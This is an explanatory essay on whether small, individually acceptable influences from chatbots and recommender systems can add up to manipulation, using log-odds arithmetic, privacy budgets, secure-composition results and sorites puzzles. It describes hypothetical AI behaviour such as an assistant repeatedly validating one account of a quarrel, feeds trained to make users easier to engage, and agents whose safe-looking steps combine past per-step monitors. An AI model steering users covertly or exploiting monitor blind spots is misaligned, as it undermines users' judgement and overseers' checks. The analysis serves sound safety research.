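# How Many Small, Innocuous Influences Can Add Up to Manipulation

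## What it means for non-manipulation to compose

Chatbots and recommender systems (the software that picks the next post or video in a feed) change what people believe and want. Some of that influence may be manipulative, meaning it bypasses a person's judgement. Researchers mostly test for manipulation one reply or one short conversation at a time, but people use these systems for months, and a single system may have millions of users. Influences that are each too small to object to could therefore add up, in one person over time or across a population, to something that looks like manipulation. The evidence on whether they do is mixed, and it is hard to interpret without first defining what "adding up to manipulation" means.

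Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible reading of events and contains nothing prohibited, so a reviewer who saw only that reply would have nothing to flag. Over many sessions, the assistant continues to validate the same account, and its reassurance comes to fit the explanations the person has already accepted. Li and colleagues are concerned that the replies together may gradually make other explanations harder for the person to consider. They offer the case as an illustration, not as evidence that assistants in general behave this way.

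An *exchange* is one message from a system and the user's response to it or, in a feed, one item and the user's reaction. A *trajectory* is the whole history of exchanges and the changes in the user along the way. In the quarrel case, the trajectory looks bad even though every exchange looks fine.

### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Influence is any effect on what someone believes, wants or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats persuasion as influence directed at changing a belief or behaviour, and manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and it succeeds only if they survive the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation works by bypassing or weakening the listener's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting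 the facts. Deception, the deliberate causing of a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. Coercion differs from manipulation because it restricts a person's options and leaves their reasoning alone.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three families, on which manipulation bypasses reason, tricks people, or puts pressure on them short of coercion. Every family has trouble with some clear case. If manipulation is hidden influence, then a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone is not manipulating anyone, since both the nagging and its purpose are open. Trickery accounts also miss the teenager, though they cover Iago's treatment of Othello. Pressure accounts cover the nagging but not Iago. Some philosophers conclude that no definition will cover all the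 cases. This disagreement matters for long sequences of influences because the accounts differ on what makes influence manipulative.

### Four features and where they are found

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation by AI systems through four features (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) without committing to one definition. Each feature might belong to a message, to an outcome (a change in the person), or to a *policy*, the rule by which a system chooses its next message or item based on the history so far.

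A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward in training. Suppose a feed earns reward whenever a user engages with a post. Today's posts change the user slightly, which affects how easily the feed can earn reward tomorrow. If training optimises the sum of rewards over many days, the feed has an incentive to make the user easier to engage. This incentive comes from the training set-up rather than from any single post, and it can shape the policy the system learns. It also depends on the *horizon*, the number of future steps whose rewards count, because a recommender cannot get anyone addicted in a single step, as Carroll and colleagues point out. Even with the incentive, the system may not learn the behaviour, since it may have too little data or capacity.

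Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They use the word without making any claim about machine minds. One approach they discuss is to ask whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects on the world. Answering that takes many observations of the policy under varied conditions, because a single flattering reply could equally come from a plan or from chance.

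Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is attempting to change them. It comes closest to being a feature of a single message, because an advertisement posing as neutral advice is covert on its own. But in the quarrel case, each reply is openly reassuring. The user may not notice that sixty replies in a row lean the same way, and that kind of covertness exists only in the trajectory. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. On their view, people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. The nagged parent is a difficult case for this view, since few would call the teenager's campaign coercion.

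Harm is a feature of an outcome. Under the definition that Carroll and colleagues take up, an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. Applying this definition requires a *baseline* to compare with her present beliefs or preferences. Her state before she started using the system is a poor baseline because people change anyway, and many changes are good, such as a news reader becoming much better informed. The alternative is to estimate how she would have changed without the system. But "without the system" could mean a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's product or no platform at all, and each gives a different answer.

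So we can detect only covertness from a single message, and only sometimes. A test that inspects messages can still catch lies and threats, but little else. Akbulut and colleagues found a similar gap within single conversations. They distinguished *process harm* (the attempt to subvert someone's reasoning) from *outcome harm* (a detrimental change in belief or behaviour), and measured a proxy for each in nine studies with 10,101 participants. The participants who talked to the model did so for at least five turns. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour. If counting these cues does not reliably predict the effect of one conversation, it is unlikely to better predict the effect of six months of conversations.

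### Properties that compose and properties that do not

A property *composes* if its holding for each part guarantees that it holds for the whole. "Contains no threatening message" composes trivially: if no message in a conversation is a threat, then the conversation contains no threatening message, however long it runs. (The looser property of not being threatening is less well behaved. A man could text his neighbour her own address on Monday and a photograph of a burnt-out house on Tuesday.)

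Staying below a toxic dose does not compose, because doses that are each safe can add up to a toxic one. NHS Fife (2025), a Scottish health board, advises adults never to take more than two paracetamol tablets at once, to leave at least four hours between doses, and never to take more than eight tablets in a day. The daily limit has to be a separate rule because someone who took two tablets every four hours around the clock would obey the other two rules and still take twelve tablets. NHS Fife also warns that cough and cold remedies often contain paracetamol, so even someone who counts their tablets carefully can miss part of the total.

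A *single-exchange certificate* is evidence or proof that each exchange, judged alone, meets some standard of non-manipulation. How much we can infer from it about a trajectory depends on whether non-manipulation composes, like the absence of threatening messages, or doesn't, like the safe dose. We can't assume that it composes, because some safety properties don't. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two AI agents can reach a forbidden capability together even when neither can reach one alone.

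Exchanges can also combine in two ways. *Sequential composition* combines many exchanges with one user over time. Later exchanges respond to earlier ones, so order matters and effects can strengthen or cancel each other. *Population composition* combines one system's exchanges with many users. Pushing ten million people slightly in the same direction, once each, might barely change any of them and still alter an election. Akbulut and colleagues note that low-level harm to individuals may amount to large-scale harm to a society. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that harms to groups and societies differ in kind from harms to individuals, so adding up the individual harms would miss some of the collective ones.

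English law draws a similar line. *Protection from harassment or stalking* (Card and Molloy, 2016) describes two prohibitions in the Protection from Harassment Act 1997. The first covers conduct towards one person on at least two occasions. The second covers conduct towards two or more people, on at least one occasion each, where the aim is to persuade someone not to do something they are entitled to do, or to do something they are not obliged to do. Parliament introduced the second prohibition to deal with campaigns against people connected with animal research, where each target might have received only one visit or letter.

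### Three questions that are easy to run together

People who worry about accumulating influence often switch between a conceptual question, a causal question and a question about evidence, and these can have different answers.

Nagging suggests that a sequence can be manipulative even when none of its steps is. A single request for a phone is just a request, and the fortieth may use the same words, so a person who saw only the fortieth could not tell it from the first. Harassment law has reached a similar conclusion about a related wrong. Card and Molloy quote a 2011 Court of Appeal judgment in which Rix LJ observed that walking past someone's door, or ringing them and hanging up, may be neutral as a single act and become harassment through repetition, and that one cannot see this by taking the acts one at a time. In another of their cases, a man phoned to find out why his partner had not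 got a job, received no explanation, and called another 95 times in 90 minutes using automatic redial. The court held that this could amount to harassment. Under the British government's statutory guidance, *Controlling or coercive behaviour* (2023), the offence of controlling or coercive behaviour in families and relationships also concerns a pattern over time, and police officers should look beyond the incident they were called to.

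The analogy is weak in that harassment law is concerned with the effect of a course of conduct, whereas many accounts of manipulation are concerned with the process. A sceptic can therefore accept everything above and still say that if each reply gave honest reasons and the user weighed them, then the user was persuaded sixty times rather than manipulated, however badly things turned out. I think this objection overlooks selection. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane and tells them about real recent crashes. Choosing what to mention and what to leave out is part of the process of influence, and a pattern in those choices over sixty replies can't be seen in any single reply. So most accounts allow a sequence to be manipulative even if each step is unobjectionable. However, both English offences involve a person who knew or ought to have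 known what they were doing, and it is disputed whether software can manipulate without anything like that.

Conceptual work can't answer the causal question of whether small influences accumulate. The body clears paracetamol, so doses far enough apart never build up, and the effects of influences on beliefs might fade in the same way. A nudge on Monday may wear off by Friday, or a sensible friend may undo it. But the effects might also build up. Li and colleagues note that repetition can make an answer seem more credible, and that a request can become more persuasive once trust has developed.

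Reports of harm suggest that small influences can add up, but they don't settle much. According to *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for language models that serve users' well-being, the families of people harmed by chatbots describe weeks of growing reliance, withdrawal, lost sleep and grandiosity, and rarely a single catastrophic reply. Ifländer and colleagues cite a teenager who died by suicide after a recommender system had shown them more than 20,000 pieces of self-harm content. That case strongly supports concern about volume, but it is a weaker example of harmless steps, since many people would object to even one such item. It can also be unclear whether using an assistant made someone isolated or isolation led them to use it. Li and colleagues stress that telling these apart requires suitable comparisons and repeated observations.

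The evidential question is whether a single-exchange certificate supports any claim about the whole series of exchanges. The answer can be no even if small influences nearly always fade. The series may then be safe, but the certificate doesn't show that it is. Inferring safety from the certificate requires a further premise about how influence carries over, for example that the effect of each exchange disappears before the next one begins. Inspecting more replies can't test that premise, which requires studying people over time.

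### The trajectory neglect thesis

Li and colleagues use the term *trajectory neglect* for underestimating harms that depend on histories of use. They expect it when safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents. On their view, evaluators cannot conclude from finding no unacceptable response in their sample that a system is safe for sustained use. Testing longer conversations does not solve this problem if evaluators label only the final answer, since they are still assessing a single output.

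Li and colleagues attribute the neglect mostly to visibility. Anyone can copy a dangerous answer, reproduce it and assign it to a team to fix. A gradual loss of willingness to consider other views provides no such single example, and researchers must choose an outcome, a duration and a baseline before they can measure it. Li and colleagues argue that this difficulty calls for better study designs and doesn't justify giving the problem less priority. They do not claim that accumulating harms are as severe as the catastrophes that get more attention.

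They are equally firm that neither long use nor change in the user is in itself evidence of harm. People often ask for advice because they want to change. People also learn through repetition, and studies of companion chatbots over a week have reported momentary reductions in loneliness after use. Anyone who alleges harm has to name an adverse outcome and then examine how it relates to use of the system. The quarrel case shows why naming the outcome is necessary. If the user's friends really had been cheating them for years, the same sixty replies might have helped the user see it.

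## Why a property of every step can fail for the sequence

A certificate that single exchanges are non-manipulative may or may not cover the sixty replies about the quarrel, depending on what "non-manipulative" means. If it means "contains no manipulative step", the whole sequence passes whenever every reply does, just as a conversation is free of threats if none of its messages is threatening. This does little to reassure people who worry about the sixty replies, because they already accept that each one is non-manipulative on its own.

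Other standards apply to the whole conversation. One could require that the conversation change the user's belief by less than some total amount, or that it leave her believing roughly what she would have believed without it. Limits on each exchange can imply a limit on the total, but only with a rule for adding up the effects. The second standard is harder to check because a record of the conversation doesn't show what she would have believed without it.

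### How small pushes add up

Percentages are a bad scale for adding up changes in belief, because fifty shifts of 2.5 percentage points would take a belief from 50% to 175%. *Log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of a belief's probability to that of its negation, avoid this problem. A belief held at 50% has log-odds of 0, and no finite number of pushes can take it past 100%. Independent pieces of evidence add on this scale because Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds by one factor for each piece, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

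Suppose a certificate guarantees that no exchange moves a user's log-odds by more than 0.1, a figure chosen only for illustration. A shift of 0.1 takes an undecided user from 50% to 52.5%, which she may well not notice, and a user already at 90% to about 91%.

If fifty exchanges each push the belief by the full 0.1 in the same direction, and none of the effects fade, the total is 50 × 0.1 = 5, and the belief goes from 50% to about 99%. In general, N such pushes of size e add up to N × e.

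If each push goes up or down at random, most of the movement cancels. The square of the total movement is the sum of the squared pushes plus a cross-term for every pair of pushes. A cross-term is positive if the two pushes go in the same direction and negative if they go in opposite directions, so the cross-terms average zero. For N pushes of size e, the squared total therefore averages N × e², and the typical distance from the start is √N × e. For fifty pushes, this is about 0.71, which typically leaves the belief near 67% or 33%.

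Effects can also wear off. Suppose the pushes all go the same way, but a tenth of the accumulated effect fades at each step. If each push adds e and r is the share retained (here 0.9), the total after successive exchanges is e, then e + re, then e + re + r²e, and so on. It never exceeds e/(1 − r), which here is 0.1/0.1 = 1 and corresponds to a belief of about 73%. At that ceiling, a tenth of the accumulated effect equals one push, so each exchange only replaces what has faded.

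| Pushes of 0.1 | Size of the total | Belief after 10 | After 50 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, no fading | N × e | 73% | 99% | over 99.99% |
| Random directions, no fading (typical result) | √N × e | 58% or 42% | 67% or 33% | 90% or 10% |
| Same direction, a tenth fades each time | at most e/(1 − r) | 66% | 73% | 73% |

The same certificate holds in every row, so it is compatible with both near-certainty after fifty exchanges and a moderate change that stops growing. Predicting the outcome also requires knowing the direction of the pushes and how long they last.

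Real pushes are unlikely to be perfectly aligned or perfectly random. Suppose 60% go one way and 40% the other. The lean adds an average of only 0.02 per exchange, but its total grows with N while the random scatter grows with √N, so it overtakes the scatter after about 24 exchanges. After 500 exchanges, the lean has added 10 and the typical scatter is about 2. A reviewer who read ten of the replies would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding no majority in the favoured direction.

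The ceiling is very sensitive to the rate of fading. If half of the accumulated effect fades at each step, the belief never gets past 55%. If only 1% fades, the ceiling is above 99.99%, though the belief needs hundreds of exchanges to approach it. The rate also depends on how often someone uses the system, since forgetting presumably follows the clock and not the number of messages. If a tenth fades per day, a user with one exchange a day levels off at 73%. A user with ten exchanges a day retains about 99% of the effect from one exchange to the next, and her ceiling is above 99.9%. So a study of light users could correctly find a harmless plateau and still be a poor guide to heavy ones. (Paracetamol has a minimum gap between doses for much the same reason.)

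The model assumes that every push has the same size, so its results are not a forecast. Pushes could shrink in effect if a user starts to discount a source that always leans one way, or grow if a system gets better at finding the ones that work.

### Conditions that every step preserves

Some properties do carry over from steps to sequences of any length. An *inductive invariant* is a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves, so it holds after any number of steps. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) notes that arguments of this form can prove any *safety property*, which is a property that forbids some identifiable bad event in a system's history.

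In the fading example, the condition that the accumulated effect is at most 1 is an invariant. If it holds before a push of 0.1, then nine tenths of the effect plus 0.1 is also at most 1, so no sequence of such pushes can take the effect above 1. Without fading, the condition is not an invariant, since a push of 0.1 takes an effect of 0.95 to 1.05. The two cases have the same limit on each push and differ only in how the user's mind carries influence forward, which a certificate about messages does not describe.

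A designer who can't rely on fading could create an invariant by making the permitted step depend on the running total. For example, a system might withhold any push that would move the user's log-odds more than 0.5 from their starting value, which keeps an undecided user below about 62%. The system still checks each step, but it has to track the combined effect of the earlier ones.

*Safety drift* among AI agents shows why a monitor's memory matters. *SafetyDrift* (2026) uses the term for a sequence of actions that each look safe in their immediate context but together produce an unsafe outcome. For example, reading an internal document and sending an email may each be safe, but if the document contains passwords, an agent that reads it and then sends an email may leak them. *SafetyDrift* correctly concludes that a monitor which judges each step independently cannot detect such cases. In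 this example, a monitor only needs to remember whether the agent has read any passwords. It can then block any later email, which makes "no email after passwords" an invariant.

To judge influence, the monitor would have to track how far the user's beliefs have moved. It can only estimate this, whereas a computer can log which files an agent has opened.

### What a budget can guarantee

A budget is an invariant on a running total. Each step adds some amount to the total, and the system may take a step only if the new total stays within a fixed limit. Applying budgets to influence raises practical problems, but the mathematics is well developed for *differential privacy*, a standard for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member.

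Privacy researchers had to deal early with harmless disclosures that together reveal something private. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives the example of an employer that pays for health care and can see how many employees are receiving prenatal care. A single count isn't specific to anyone, but if the count rises on the day a woman joins the company, the employer can infer from two innocuous counts that she is pregnant. Differential privacy guards against this by adding enough random noise to each count that the difference between them doesn't reveal her pregnancy.

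An analysis is ε-differentially private if a change in one person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of exp(ε). Someone trying to learn about that person from the result can therefore shift their log-odds by at most ε. If ε is 0.1, someone who starts at 50% can reach at most 52.5% after one analysis, which is the same push as in the example above.

The *basic composition* theorem adds up the limits, so fifty analyses at 0.1 each are together private at 50 × 0.1 = 5. Steinke shows that this worst case can occur, so no general theorem can guarantee a lower total without some further allowance. But in his example it occurs only if the random noise falls on the same side in every analysis, and for fifty analyses the chance of that is about one in a quadrillion.

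*Advanced composition* uses this rarity by allowing the guarantee to fail with a small probability δ. The limit is then ½Nε² + √(2 ln(1/δ) × Nε²). For fifty analyses with ε = 0.1 and a δ of one in a million, this is 0.25 + 3.72, or about 3.97, compared with 5 under basic composition. The difference grows with the number of analyses. With the same ε and δ, a thousand analyses have a limit of 100 under basic composition and about 21.6 under advanced composition. For fewer than about thirty analyses, basic composition gives the smaller limit.

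This version of the theorem treats the analyses as independent, but in a conversation a chatbot can choose each reply based on what the user has just written. *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) gives a version in which an adversary chooses each new analysis, and the data it runs on, after seeing the earlier results. The formula is slightly looser and gives about 4.24 for the same fifty steps. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) proves a tighter limit that also allows these adaptive choices.

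Basic composition also applies to influence. If no exchange can move a user's log-odds by more than 0.1, whatever came before it, then fifty exchanges cannot move them by more than 5. Adapting each exchange to the earlier ones does not by itself break this limit, because the cap on each exchange holds for every possible history. But the limit is often too weak to be useful, since a shift of 5 can take an undecided person from 50% to over 99% confidence.

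The square-root saving does not carry over, because it depends on the noise that the analyst adds, and that noise cannot make every result more probable under the same version of the data. Steinke explains that if every result were exp(ε) times as probable under one version as under the other, the probabilities under the first version would sum to exp(ε), but they have to sum to 1. The average loss of privacy per step is therefore at most ½ε², which here is 0.005, compared with a maximum of 0.1 for any single step.

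Nothing similar stops a chatbot from reassuring the same user in the same direction sixty times. A user would regain the protection if she knew exactly how the chatbot selected its replies and discounted them correctly, because a reassurance she fully expected would give her almost no evidence. Most users know much less than this about the chatbots they use.

Influence is also harder to bound than privacy loss. An analyst knows how much noise she has added and can prove a value for ε, but nobody can derive from the text of a reply the largest effect it could have on a reader. Privacy accounting also never subtracts past losses, because a snoop can keep every result. A similar budget for influence would overstate any that fades as people forget what they read or friends talk them out of it.

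### Secure parts that leak when connected

Budgets work because the limit on each step holds regardless of the other steps. Some guarantees about parts fail once the parts are connected, even if each part leaks nothing on its own. Computer scientists found this when they tried to build secure networks out of secure components.

They were working on systems that serve both people with clearance to see secrets and people without it. The classic requirement for such systems is *noninterference*. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) defines it as the requirement that a person without clearance observe exactly what she would have observed if the cleared person had done nothing. The original requirement applies only to systems whose inputs fully determine their outputs, so researchers proposed related conditions for other systems. One of these, *deducibility security*,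 requires that what a person without clearance sees never lets her rule out any sequence of secret inputs.

*Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) presents a counterexample by Daryl McCullough, one of the report's authors, in which two systems meet this condition separately but fail it together. System A receives secret messages and also sends some out at random moments. At some point it sends a public "stop" signal and then a public "odd" or "even", according to the total number of secret messages received and sent. An outsider learns nothing about the secret inputs from this, because an extra outgoing message could always have changed whether the total was odd or even. System B works the same way, except that it receives the stop signal instead of sending it.

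Suppose the two systems are connected so that each one's outgoing secret messages go into the other and A's stop signal stops B. Every message between them adds one to both counts. As long as no secret message arrives from outside, the counts match and both systems give the same output, "odd" or "even". If the outputs differ, the outsider can deduce that at least one secret message has come in from outside. The leak is small, but Brackin and colleagues note that it is not difficult to combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one.

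McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, worked out which ways of connecting systems can make a security property fail for the whole even though it holds for each part. The properties he studied generally still held when systems ran side by side or in a chain, where one feeds the next. In a loop, where the second system also feeds back into the first, only some of the stricter properties were sure to hold. He also attributed the failure in a similar example by McCullough to feedback.

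McLean also showed that connecting two systems in a feedback loop can create a leak that neither has alone. In his example, each system outputs "nothing to cancel" half of the time when it has no secret message to process. Each is so fast that a malicious program can't keep it busy, so the program can't signal anything to an outsider through either system alone. In a loop, however, the two systems pass a secret message back and forth, so one of them is always busy with it. Both systems output "nothing to cancel" simultaneously 25% of the time if the program sends no messages, and never if it sends one. By choosing whether to send a message, the program can transmit about 0.17 bits per symbol to the outsider.

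McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, describes a condition stronger than noninterference, called *restrictiveness*, that does compose. Roughly, if two states of a system look the same to an outsider, then inputs that look the same to her must lead to states that still look the same. Every step preserves this condition, so it works like an invariant. System B violates restrictiveness because a secret message just before "stop" changes whether B then outputs "odd" or "even". Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, later proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference itself composes without feedback, and described a way of connecting systems that preserves it even with feedback.

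Conversations have feedback too. A chatbot's reply affects what the user asks next, and her question affects the next reply. Evaluators who test replies against a fixed list of prompts remove this feedback, so they test the arrangement in which guarantees about the parts are most likely to hold for the whole. These theorems give a reason not to assume that a result obtained without feedback still holds with it, but they are about secrets, not persuasion, and don't show that conversations amplify influence.

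### Why one history cannot show that a user was not steered

Noninterference also compares what happened with what would have happened, which matters for influence. Clarkson and Schneider call a property a *trace property* if one can check it one history at a time, so that a system has the property when every history passes. "The system never writes to the network after reading a file" is a trace property, because each history either contains that sequence or doesn't.

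Noninterference is not a trace property, because whether it permits a given history depends on whether the system would produce the same public outputs with the secret commands removed. Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term *hyperproperties* for properties of sets of histories, such as noninterference. Another of their examples is an average response time of under one second across all runs of a system. A slow run is acceptable if the other runs are fast enough, so it can't be judged on its own.

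*Hypercontracts* (2021) illustrates the difference with a system whose one-bit output is allowed to depend on a public bit but not on a secret bit. Suppose that in one run the secret and the output are both 1. If the output would still have been 1 with a secret of 0, nothing has leaked, but if it would have been 0, the system is copying the secret to its public output. The observed run is the same in both cases. *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (2022) states generally that one cannot decide whether a hyperproperty holds by analysing histories in isolation.

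"The user was not steered" has the same structure. A natural way to make it precise is to require that the user's final belief be within some tolerance of the belief she would have reached under the baseline. Suppose she starts at 50% and ends at 73% after fifty exchanges. Events in the news might have taken her to 73% anyway, or she might have stayed at 50%. The chat log and her final belief could be the same in both cases, so inspecting them cannot settle which is true. The claim is causal, and *Concurrent Hyperproperties* (2023) lists causality among the notions that hyperproperties can express.

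Clarkson and Schneider also show that a system can stop satisfying a hyperproperty when some of its possible behaviors are removed. Their example is a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. It meets the policy because its possible outputs don't depend on the secret. A program that always outputs the secret bit violates the policy, even though the first program could have done everything it does.

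Suppose one assistant picks at random among several fair readings of a user's quarrel, while another always picks the reading the user already favours. Every conversation with the second assistant could also have occurred with the first. So a test that examines conversations one at a time, and passes everything the first assistant could produce, must also pass the second. Only a comparison across many conversations can reveal how the second assistant chooses.

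A property that compares histories can still compose. Differential privacy, for example, compares what happens with and without a change in one person's data, and it composes well. Similarly, if each exchange shifted the user's final belief by at most 0.1 relative to the baseline, whatever state she was in beforehand, fifty exchanges could shift it by at most 5. Showing that each exchange stays within that limit is much harder than reviewing messages. Someone would have to compare users with and without the exchange, including both new users and those with a long history with the system, and check that later events don't magnify the difference.

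Clarkson and Schneider prove that running copies of software side by side can sometimes avoid the problem. If a violation always shows up in some set of at most k histories, one can treat k copies of the system as a single larger system and look for an invariant of the larger system. With two copies, the invariant might be that their public outputs never differ. Researchers can't run a person twice from the same starting point, but they can do this with simulated users, or they can randomly assign real people to use a system or not and compare the groups. That comparison estimates the average effect, which could be zero even if the system steered users in opposite directions.

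### When steps combine instead of adding up

In the arithmetic above, each push contributes something on its own. Steps can also be harmless alone and matter only in combination. The theorem in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, from March 2026, covers this case for AI agents that pool their capabilities, such as searching a database or making a payment. The theorem uses rules of the form "anyone with all of these capabilities can obtain that one". A set of capabilities is safe if no chain of rules leads from it to a forbidden capability.

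The proof requires three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and one rule, that u₁ and u₂ together give f. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ is safe, because the rule requires both. Together, the two agents can reach f, so the union of two safe sets can be unsafe. The failure requires at least three capabilities, because two must be separate and safe and a third must be forbidden. It also can't occur if every rule has a single precondition, because then one of the agents could already reach alone anything they could reach together.

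Cosimo Spera, who wrote the paper, acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. Logicians knew that safe sets need not stay safe when combined, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine privileges. His contribution is to apply the idea to AI agents and give evidence that it is relevant to them. Of 900 sequences of tool use from public benchmarks, 42.6% contained a step that needed several capabilities at once.

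The framework also suggests a sound way to check groups of agents. Every subset of a safe set is safe, so a set is unsafe exactly when it contains one of the smallest unsafe combinations. A developer with a complete list of these combinations can test any group of agents by checking whether their pooled capabilities include one. It is easy to check whether a combination belongs on the list, because it must lead to a forbidden capability and stop doing so if any one of its members is removed. But the list can be very long. If a forbidden capability requires twenty others, and each of those can be obtained in two separate ways, there are more than a million smallest unsafe combinations.

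All of this applies to influence only by analogy. Suppose one reply persuades a user that her sister lied about money, and another, weeks later, persuades her that people who lie about money never change. Neither reply alone gives her much reason to break off contact, but together they might. A researcher who measured each reply's immediate effect on that decision would find almost no effect from whichever reply came first. In this case, the combined effect becomes visible only after the last reply, rather than growing steadily with N or √N.

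The analogy is loose. An agent in Spera's model never loses a capability, whereas the user may have forgotten the first reply by the time the second arrives. His rules also always work, whereas a person can accept two premises and still reject the conclusion. Every good argument with two premises has this structure too, so a conclusion that follows only from several replies together is not in itself a sign of manipulation.

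## Puzzles about steps too small to matter

A push of 0.1 in log-odds is small but can still be added to other pushes. Other steps seem too small to count at all, yet repeating them often enough can have a terrible result. One more reassuring reply about a quarrel, for example, may change nothing that the user would notice, so sending it may seem harmless. Philosophers have studied this kind of reasoning mostly through examples about sand, pain and money. They disagree about where it goes wrong, and their answers support different rules for small influences.

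### Heaps of sand and cups of coffee

The *sorites paradox*, or paradox of the heap, starts from two claims that seem obvious. Ten thousand grains of sand form a heap, and taking one grain from a heap leaves a heap. But anyone who applies the second claim 9,995 times has to conclude that five grains form a heap, which is false.

Claims like "one grain can't make the difference" are known as *tolerance principles*. Elson (2016) explains in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that philosophers widely agree such a principle can't hold for every number of grains, but disagree about why. Some think there is an exact smallest heap, but that people don't know, and perhaps can't know, how many grains it has. Others think our use of the word "heap" has never fixed an exact number, so the principle fails somewhere but it is indeterminate where. On both views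 the principle is false, even though nobody can identify the grain that makes the difference.

Similar puzzles arise from the limits of perception. Economists had generally assumed that indifference is *transitive*, meaning that someone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, is also indifferent between A and C. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, studied preferences for which this fails. In his example, as reported by Suzuki (2010) in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, a man prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Someone prepares 401 cups, the first with one cube and each later cup with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last has five. The man is indifferent between any cup and the next, but he still prefers the first to the last.

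Luce's *semiorder* describes preferences like these. In the simplest version, each option has a utility, and a person prefers one option to another only if its utility is higher by more than a fixed threshold. Suppose the coffee drinker's threshold is half a cube. His indifference is not transitive, but his preferences still are, because if A beats B by more than half a cube and B beats C by more than half a cube, then A beats C by more than a whole cube.

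Whether he notices a difference therefore depends on which cups he compares. If he compares each cup with the one before it, he will make 400 comparisons and never object. If he compares each cup with the first, he will object at the fifty-first step, when the difference reaches 0.51 of a cube.

### The self-torturer

Warren Quinn's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990) adds a payment for every step. In Elson's restatement, a man wears a device he can never take off, with a dial running from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may turn the dial up by one setting, but he can never turn it down. Each turn increases the electric current through his body and earns him $10,000. He can't feel any difference between adjacent settings, though the higher ones are agonising.

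At setting 0, he would feel no different if he moved to setting 1 and would have $10,000 more, so he turns the dial. The same is true at setting 1. At setting 500 he is already in pain, but 501 would feel no worse and he would still get the money. Since his reason for advancing never changes, he goes all the way to 1,000, where he has $10 million and is in constant agony. He would now gladly give up the whole fortune to return to 0.

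His preferences form a cycle, because he prefers each setting to the one before it but prefers the first setting to the last. Standard theories of rational choice require transitive preferences, so they imply that he is irrational. Quinn found this unsatisfying because each of the man's preferences looks ordinary. Most people would accept $10,000 for a change they couldn't feel, and most would refuse a lifetime of agony at any price. Quinn thought that the man should choose an acceptable stopping point and stick to it, even though when he got there he would still prefer to go one step further.

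### Three diagnoses

Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, reject the claim that every setting feels the same as the next. As Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012) recount the argument in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, the self-torturer first tries the settings many times in varying order and describes how each one feels. He describes the lowest and highest settings differently, so how often he uses a given description must change between some neighbouring settings. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next 4%. That is evidence of a difference in pain, even if he can't detect it on any one occasion. He should therefore expect slightly more pain from the higher setting, and at some point the extra pain will no longer be worth $10,000.

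Tenenbaum and Raffman object that he may care only about how he feels now, and statistics about other occasions don't show that he feels any worse now. They also describe a smoker for whom every cigarette carries the same small risk of cancer and gives the same pleasure. If one cigarette is worth the risk, so is the next. Under standard theory, the smoker may then either refuse every cigarette or smoke every one, but smoking a few and then quitting seems sensible.

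Their own solution is to accept the reasoning about each step taken alone but reject the inference to the whole series. They compare the self-torturer to someone writing a book. Reading one more newspaper article on a Sunday afternoon won't prevent the writer from finishing, and the same is true of every article, but a writer who always read one more would never finish. To be rational, the writer must write enough over the whole period. The writer can also rationally get back to work at a particular moment even if, considered alone, reading another article would be better.

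The self-torturer likewise wants enough money and a life relatively free of pain. He must stop at some setting acceptable on both counts, but no particular one is required. If he goes too far, his pattern of choices is irrational even though no single turn of the dial was. Tenenbaum and Raffman call this *top-down irrationality*. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, also thinks one can accept that advancing is always the best way to satisfy the man's preferences and still deny that he should always advance.

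Two of Tenenbaum and Raffman's variations show that the same small step can be sensible as a one-off and also part of an irrational series. In one, the self-torturer has amnesia. At each stage he believes that an accidental injury caused his pain, and he has no reason to expect further offers. He seems reasonable every time he takes the money, but he still ends in agony. In the other, a man with chronic back pain is offered $100,000 to accept a single injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse, and he should accept.

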